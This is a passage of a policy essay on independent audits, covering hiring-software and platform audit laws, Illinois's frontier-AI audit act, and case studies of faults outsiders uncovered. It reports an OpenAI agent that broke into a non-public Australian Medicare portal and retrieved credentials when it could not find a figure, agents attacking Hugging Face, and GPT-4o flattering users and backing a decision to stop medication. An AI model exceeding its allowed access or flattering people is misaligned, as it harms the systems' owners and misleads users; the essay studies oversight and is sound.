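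Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the three Hugging Face investigators, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on existing tests may mean only that training has taught the model to do well on them. She therefore wants the evidence made public, so that researchers can argue about it and eventually agree on standards.

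If she is right, the redactions in November did more damage than similar redactions would in a financial audit. A reader of a company's accounts can trust the auditor without seeing the invoices, because accountants broadly agree on how to judge an invoice. No such agreement exists on how to judge whether AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, so a reader who can't see the evidence has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

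Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is also reasonable, and it would apply to almost any evidence about how a developer makes progress. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, a regulator. The regulator could then ask a second group of experts to read the unpublished evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

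## Laws that require or organise audits

METR can examine Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it, but a law can require a company to be audited. Two such laws, New York City's on hiring software and the European Union's on large online platforms, have been in force long enough to have a track record. Illinois will start requiring audits of frontier AI developers in 2028.

### Hiring software in New York City

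New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers in the city may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex, race and ethnic group, and compares these rates as impact ratios. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

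Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure, though the employer may be liable under federal discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices on behalf of imaginary job seekers. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Outsiders can't tell whether employers that hadn't posted them broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and the CV and the interview 35% each, the tool probably falls outside the law, but an employer that gives the same software's score 40% and the other two 30% each needs an audit.

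Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge it. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, that it thinks its tool is exempt, or that it has an audit it does not want to disclose. The public cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. It might provide the evidence that starts a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the maximum of $547,500 for a single violation that lasts all year.

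For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one.

Most of these audits showed no breach of the four-fifths rule, but the auditors often lacked the sex or race of many applicants, and the missing data could change the result. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. It also selects 40 of 200 people whose sex wasn't recorded. If all 200 were women, the women's rate would fall to 220 in 600 and the ratio to 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold. This is the extreme case, but readers can't tell the true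 ratio from the reported 0.90 alone.

Gerchick and colleagues also object that the required figures don't match how employers use the tools. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of those are men, the interview rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43 that the law does not require anyone to publish.

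In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department in charge. When the Comptroller's staff rechecked the posted audits of 32 companies, they found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it concerned.

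All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more compliant. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it relies on complaints and was losing most of them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but refused to set up a way of finding violators nobody had complained about.

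That refusal matters most. *Null Compliance* had blamed the law, which it said gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller read the same law as allowing such investigations. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask employers that have posted nothing which tools they use and how much weight they give those tools, which would answer the students' question.

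The department may now do more. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. However, the commissioner's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so his staff will have to split their time between those and hiring tools.

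### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor judges whether the company meets each of its obligations and recommends fixes where it doesn't. The company publishes the report and its response to the recommendations. Article 40 requires the same companies to give researchers access to data.

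The accounting firm KPMG itself audits TikTok. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in Compact, gives KPMG's count of the audit opinions from the first two rounds.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

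Two more services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, should have published reports in the second round but had not done so by December 2025, according to KPMG.

In the second round, only 6% of the individual ratings were negative, but 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion because one failed obligation is enough to produce one. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would fail at least one about 95% of the time. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a careless platform from a fairly careful one, and readers have to check the rating for each obligation.

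The fall from 11% to 6% may also make the platforms look more compliant than they are. The three shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out every obligation on which the auditor gave no opinion, including some of the most important. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which the accounting firm EY reached no conclusion about Facebook. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance with those provisions and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits an auditor to withhold a conclusion for this reason. In any audit, someone else may have evidence that the auditor lacks, and a second opinion would be most useful on the obligations under investigation.

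Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite an open investigation and was the only auditor to fault a platform's handling of systemic risks, such as threats to elections. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those risks, citing the investigation. For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld opinions where an investigation was open, as an industry group it belongs to had advised auditors to do.

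Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it. But of the 19 services that have been through two rounds of audits, only X and the shopping site AliExpress changed auditors. FTI, which reported the most faults, lost X as a client, as the inequality for auditors' incentives would predict. Other auditors will have noticed this, whatever X's reasons were.

Three firms (EY, KPMG and Deloitte) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Holznagel mainly objects to the criteria they used. EY copied the law's text and added Facebook's own definitions of the law's vague terms, and EY's contract ruled out legal interpretation. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook takes "frequently" to mean seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. EY could confirm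 that Facebook followed this rule without assessing whether it was strict enough.

The auditors also did little testing. EY said it checked that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content by inspecting a submission and seeing that the confirmation arrived. EY did check the code of YouTube's recommender system, reading it along with the documentation and finding that the main parameters matched what YouTube tells the public. But EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give any assurance on how the platforms' algorithms are designed, operated or monitored. This is a large omission, because recommendations are a main source of the risks the Act was meant to reduce.

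Even these cautious audits made some useful facts public. Facebook's seven-violation rule is public because the auditor had to list the company's benchmarks, and a regulator can now decide whether to accept the rule. FTI's report also shows that the Act allows a tougher audit, so the Commission could improve the audits without new legislation by stating that an open investigation is no reason to withhold an opinion. It had not done so by December 2025, when Albert wrote. The third round, for 2025–26, adds several subjects, including a code of conduct on disinformation.

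### Illinois and the frontier developers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already require frontier developers to publish their safety plans, but neither law requires an audit of whether the developers follow them.

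The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The first threshold is based on the computing used in training, not the model's capabilities, so a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing would not be covered.

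From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may forbid note-taking.

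The auditor mostly checks whether the company has followed its own plan. The Act requires each large developer to write a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, such as how it secures its weights and how it decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model poses that risk. If it promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a test of biological knowledge, the auditor would check whether it ran the test and added the safeguards, but the Act doesn't require her to judge whether 80% is too high.

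EY's audit of Facebook had a similar weakness, but here the developer can't quietly lower its standards, because it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could reveal that nobody senior is responsible for a risk.

The first audits may contain little evidence of how frameworks work in practice, because the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to be audited. An auditor who started work in January 2028 could examine a framework's design, as in a Type 1 SOC 2 report, but would not have a year of operation to review.

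Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. This seems a mistake, because a state official bound to secrecy could check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or just hides something embarrassing, and the Act already exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from freedom of information requests.

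The Act does not penalise a company for a bad audit report, but it does penalise skipping the audit or failing to follow the company's own framework. A report that lists deviations from the framework therefore gives the attorney general a starting point for a case. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

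### Schemes that oblige nobody

California's SB 813 sets up designated verification organisations that can check AI developers, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. Developers do not have to use these organisations, so companies with something to hide can opt out, as they can with the proposed federal clearinghouse. A second Californian measure, AB 1405, creates a register where buyers can find AI auditors, but being listed is no substitute for accreditation. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of licensing.

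The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It sets out four layers of control but assigns nobody to enforce them, so a company that broke its commitments would risk little beyond its reputation. The accord probably couldn't replace the Illinois audits. Illinois lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

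### Outside checks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that scores people for loans or screens job applicants as high-risk, but lets the maker assess whether it complies. The hypothetical bank could therefore declare that its loan model met the Act's requirements even if no outsider had run it. The Act requires assessment by notified bodies mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices.

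The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out the details for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers something to gain from a shortage.

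The results go to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model, and the public may get only a summary. The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code. It lets the Commission evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. These experts would have no obligations to the developer, so this power could be more valuable than the code's promise.

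### The laws side by side

The table omits the California and Virginia schemes and the White House accord because none of them requires anyone to undergo an audit. It includes the EU code because signing it creates a commitment, although the code calls for evaluation rather than a full audit.

| | Who must be checked | Against what | By whom | Who reads the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
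| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers using covered hiring tools | No pass mark | An auditor the employer hires | Anyone who finds the summary | Nothing under this law |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Platforms with over 45 million EU users a month | The Act, often as the platform defines it | An auditor the platform hires | Regulators, and the public in redacted form | A duty to respond; possible fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaking the Act |
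| Illinois, from 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | The Act and the company's own framework | An auditor the company hires | The state and the public, both with redactions | Possible penalties of $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| EU, code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The signatory's own risk limits | Evaluators the company finds | The AI Office; perhaps a public summary | Possible action by the Commission under the AI Act |

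Under every law in the table, the audited company chooses its own auditor. None of these laws uses random assignment of auditors or back-checks of their work, which helped make Gujarat's auditors far more honest. Illinois has a useful ban on paying auditors according to their results, but a developer there could still replace a strict auditor after a year, as X did, without giving a reason.

The criteria are nearly as weak. New York's law requires a precise measurement but sets no limit, while the Illinois and EU laws impose duties but largely let companies set the limits themselves. A legislature could fairly say that nobody yet knows where to set a limit for catastrophic risk, but it couldn't say the same about hiring, where the four-fifths rule has existed for decades.

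### Cost, scarce auditors and legal cover

Cost, the first objection people raise to compulsory audits, is a weak one for frontier developers. METR valued the AI use behind its six-day investigation at OpenAI at about $400,000. An audit costing ten times that would take 0.8% of the revenue of the smallest company Illinois's law covers. Cost is a stronger objection for small employers in New York, though many employers rent the same tool and can sometimes share one audit of it.

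The shortage of auditors is more serious. A law that takes effect before there are enough competent auditors will push companies towards the large accounting firms, which have the staff but, judging by the European reports, are reluctant to examine algorithms. To address this, Illinois allowed a year and a half between signature and the first audits, and it accepts auditors who contract with outside experts. A legal duty also creates steady demand, which may persuade more people to become auditors. But the Illinois Act doesn't define "financial interest". If free use of a company's models counted as one, an organisation like METR might have to start paying for access.

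Critics also fear that companies will use audits to shield themselves from liability. A developer sued over a disaster could cite three clean reports, even though the auditors had checked little beyond whether it followed its own plan. The Illinois Act gives such a company no formal immunity, since it leaves every other legal duty and remedy in place. But it excuses false statements about risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and a clean audit would help a company argue that its statement met both conditions.

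Companies, by contrast, worry that audits will expose them to legal action. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report can show regulators where to look and become evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court. This fear may already have stopped employers in New York from posting audits on their websites. Legislators could reduce it by promising not to penalise companies for faults that their own audits find and they promptly repair, while still letting injured people sue.

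## Faults that the public found and institutions missed

A legal duty to check a product doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. In the United States, carmakers must show that a model meets emissions limits before they can sell it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) shared the duty to check Volkswagen's diesel cars. The cars passed the official tests from 2008 to 2015, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. CARB's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, put the number of cars at about 482,000.

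### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Carmakers did most of the testing themselves, before and after sale. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the EPA retested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither the carmakers' tests nor the EPA's found a problem. European governments missed it too. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) criticised them for relying on tests done in the carmakers' own laboratories and supervised by technical firms that the carmakers hired.

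In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen later admitted, in its plea agreement with the Justice Department, that its engineers had written software to recognise that sequence. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the test and much less thoroughly at other times, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. From 2013 the software also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during the laboratory test. American law calls such software a "defeat device". The EPA had been catching carmakers with defeat devices since the 1970s, and had accused Volkswagen itself in 1973, so it had good reason to vary the test.

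The people who exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to use cars built for America's stricter limits to show European legislators that cleaner diesels were possible, so it gave a team at West Virginia University $69,387 to test some. *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* (Thiruvengadam, 2019), a set of slides by a member of the team, says that serendipity played a major role.

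In spring 2013 the team fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove the cars on five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. The two Volkswagens also went through the official test at CARB's laboratory. The table gives the NOx results as multiples of the legal limit, from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

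| | Official laboratory test | Road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Passat | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | not tested | 1 or less, but about 10 on the hilly route |

The same Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. A fault in the car could not explain the difference, because it would have raised emissions in the laboratory too, and the team had found no fault codes. Cold starts could not explain it either, because the road tests began with warm engines. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

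Tests on three cars could not show why the Volkswagens behaved this way. Thompson and colleagues called the Volkswagens Vehicles A and B and drew no conclusions about other cars. The team had found a discrepancy that someone with more power had to explain. Thiruvengadam stresses that they never found a defeat device.

CARB took up the question with the EPA after the report came out in May 2014. Volkswagen already knew about the results. The company's head of environmental compliance in America wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." Managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Their staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and in December the company announced a voluntary recall. CARB kept testing and asked increasingly specific questions.

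The regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced it on 18 September, 16 months after the university's report.

In March 2015, staff from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured CARB that their larger diesel engines did not have the problem. Even during this investigation, CARB took their word and approved the engines the next day. CARB (2015) later tested two models with these engines on driving patterns that differed from the standard ones, and both behaved like the smaller cars.

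In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Two months later, the European Parliament's committee reported that EU member states had imposed no penalties on carmakers over the affair.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Regulators had a duty to check Volkswagen's cars, but no outside body had to check the accuracy of Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The Japanese company Fujitsu ran the system. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for any shortfall. If Horizon showed that a branch should have £5,000 more than was in the till, the subpostmaster had to pay the £5,000 or risk prosecution.

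Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself, acting as investigator and prosecutor while also claiming to have lost the money. Its financial auditor, EY, audited the company's accounts as a whole, and a shortfall of a few thousand pounds in one branch was far too small to matter to them. EY warned management in 2011 about weak controls over access to the system, but nobody had asked it to check whether individual subpostmasters owed money.

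The courts might have served as a check. Under a 1984 law, anyone who used computer records as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this impractical and argued that most computer errors are either obvious or due to wrong data. Parliament repealed the rule with effect from 2000. Courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

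The presumption is reasonable for a single reading from a reliable machine but can be badly wrong for a system that produces thousands of readings. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall only once in 10,000 times. It would still create about 14 false shortfalls a year. A prosecutor who pursues only branches with shortfalls will meet these errors far more often than the overall error rate suggests.

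Defendants could challenge the presumption with evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records, and defendants might not know which ones to request. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that this engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not pass that advice on to Misra at the time.

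Subpostmasters found the pattern themselves. Alan Bates lost his branch in Wales in 2003 after refusing to accept its unexplained shortfalls, and he contacted Computer Weekly the following year. In May 2009 the magazine published an article by Rebecca Thomson about seven subpostmasters with similar stories. Thomson could not inspect the code, so she could not prove that Horizon was at fault. But the Post Office had told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems, and the article showed them this was untrue. Bates and others formed a campaign group that year.

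In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it also revealed two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the first finding. As Second Sight became more critical, the Post Office withheld legal files the firm had asked for, and ended the firm's contract in March 2015.

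Second Sight continued to criticise the Post Office, which had hired it and could end its income. The criticism did little to help the subpostmasters, because the Post Office controlled the documents and had no duty to accept the findings.

A court finally forced disclosure of the records after 555 subpostmasters sued. On 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, had not been "remotely robust". Bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and Fraser compared the Post Office's faith in the system to insisting that the earth is flat. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

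The judgment came more than ten years after Thomson's article. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, but hundreds remained. A television drama about Bates caused public outrage in January 2024, and that May Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions with a single law. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat computer records. A sensible reform would require prosecutors to disclose a system's known errors before relying on its output.

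### ChatGPT's flattery

Users can find a fault much faster when it shows up in ordinary use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas or supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it gave more weight to the favourable figures.

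Those figures were a poor way to catch this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery, and a trial that measures whether users like the model may reward it too. The testers' impressions were more useful here because they didn't depend on users' approval.

No outside body had to approve the update, and users needed no special access to see the problem. OpenAI could also restore the old version without recalling anything.

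### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme, uses to publish statistics. Neither the website's owner nor the public noticed the breach. OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it got into the non-public part of the site.

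The dates below come mainly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
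| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the United Nations | 96 |

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Australian government did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into its own portal five weeks earlier. OpenAI found that breach only because it was reviewing old training and testing runs after the Hugging Face attack.

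OpenAI then took four weeks to report what it had found, and emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the agency might have saved a few days with a better system for urgent reports.

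OpenAI's first account was also wrong or incomplete. Its email said a review had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords or keys). But according to Gibson's summary of *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the statement OpenAI later issued with an apology, credentials were among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI says the agent did not access individual patients' records. Services Australia can check some of this against its own server logs, but OpenAI holds the record of what the agent was trying to do.

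According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency could not compel other organisations to tell it about breaches involving Medicare numbers or other identifiers it had issued. This was a known problem, and the federal auditor recommended giving the agency that power. However, the power might not have covered the June breach if the agent took no such identifiers.

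OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would in future notify those affected immediately. He also supported mandatory reporting, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Mandatory reporting would help only after a developer had found a breach, so the law would also need to require developers to search their logs.

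### Who usually detects corporate fraud

Volkswagen and Horizon are famous partly because institutions failed so badly, so they can't show how often outsiders do better. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers a broader sample of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) investigated and reported in the association's survey.

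| How the fraud came to light | Dyck and colleagues | ACFE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | about 22%, through tips |
| Media | 13% | no separate figure |
| External auditors | 10% | 3% |
| Internal auditors | not counted separately | 14% |
| Tips from anyone | not counted separately | 43% |

Dyck and colleagues' percentages leave out frauds that the company's own management or board revealed. The first column mostly covers companies that deceived investors or customers, while the second mostly covers people who stole from their employers. In both, employees uncovered more cases than external auditors did. More than 80% of the organisations in the ACFE survey had external audits of their accounts, so a lack of auditors does not explain their 3% share.

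Employees often know about a fraud because they see it at work, but they may lose their jobs if they report it. Money seems to encourage them to come forward. In health care, where American law can give whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study, compared with 14% in other industries.

These figures leave out the frauds that audits deter, so they don't show that audits are nearly useless. Suppose 100 managers are tempted to falsify their accounts, and fear of the auditor stops 60. Of the other 40, an auditor catches one, employees and reporters expose 11, and 28 get away with it. A survey of known frauds would credit auditors with one case in 12, or 8%, even though they also prevented 60 frauds. The example is invented, but the Gujarat experiment showed that factories pollute less when auditors report honestly.

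A survey would also omit the 28 frauds that nobody found. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large companies come to light. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 had forced its clients to find new auditors and brought them under unusually close scrutiny. The researchers compared these companies with others to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed.

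These findings apply only partly to AI. Fraud requires at least one person who knows about it and might report it. A trained model can have a fault that nobody at the company has noticed, as was partly true of GPT-4o's update. Whistleblower rewards can't uncover such faults, so tests and user reports matter more for finding them.

### Where the checks broke down

The same few gaps appear in very different institutions.

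| Gap | Clear example | What might have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the remit | No outside body had to check Horizon's accuracy | A named body with the duty to check it |
| The test was predictable | Volkswagen's software recognised the official test | Unannounced variations and road tests |
| The evidence came from the party under examination | Fujitsu and the Post Office held Horizon's error records | Earlier power to compel disclosure |
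| The finding had no proper recipient | OpenAI's email went to a public inbox | A named contact and a reporting deadline |
| Nobody had to act | The Post Office could ignore Second Sight | A duty to respond, with penalties |

Freund had no duty to investigate xz Utils, and the ICCT set out to show that diesel cars could be clean. Both found faults by chance, which nobody should rely on. An official with a duty to investigate would still need a test that the company couldn't anticipate. After the Volkswagen affair, CARB told carmakers that it would use enhanced tests on modern diesels. The equivalent for AI models would be to vary the questions and the accounts used to ask them.

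Checkers often have to rely on evidence from the company, because nobody else has the logs. They can reduce the risk of being misled by comparing it with something the company doesn't control, as the university team did when it measured exhaust on the road. Anonymous leaks, such as those behind the Delve allegations, can provide a similar check, though someone still has to verify them.

How quickly the people responsible corrected a fault seems to have depended most on whether someone had a duty to act. Second Sight had studied Horizon in far more detail than the West Virginia team studied Volkswagen's software. But the team's results reached regulators who could block the following year's cars, and Volkswagen confessed within 16 months. Second Sight reported to the Post Office, and Fraser's judgment came more than six years after its interim report.

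Regulators could at least promise to respond publicly to any credible outside report within a fixed time, say 60 days. Requiring enough detail to repeat the test, as bug bounties do, would filter out many poor reports, but it would also have excluded Bates in 2003, when he had only accounts that didn't balance. To help people like him, regulators would have to accept complaints without proof and look for similar ones.
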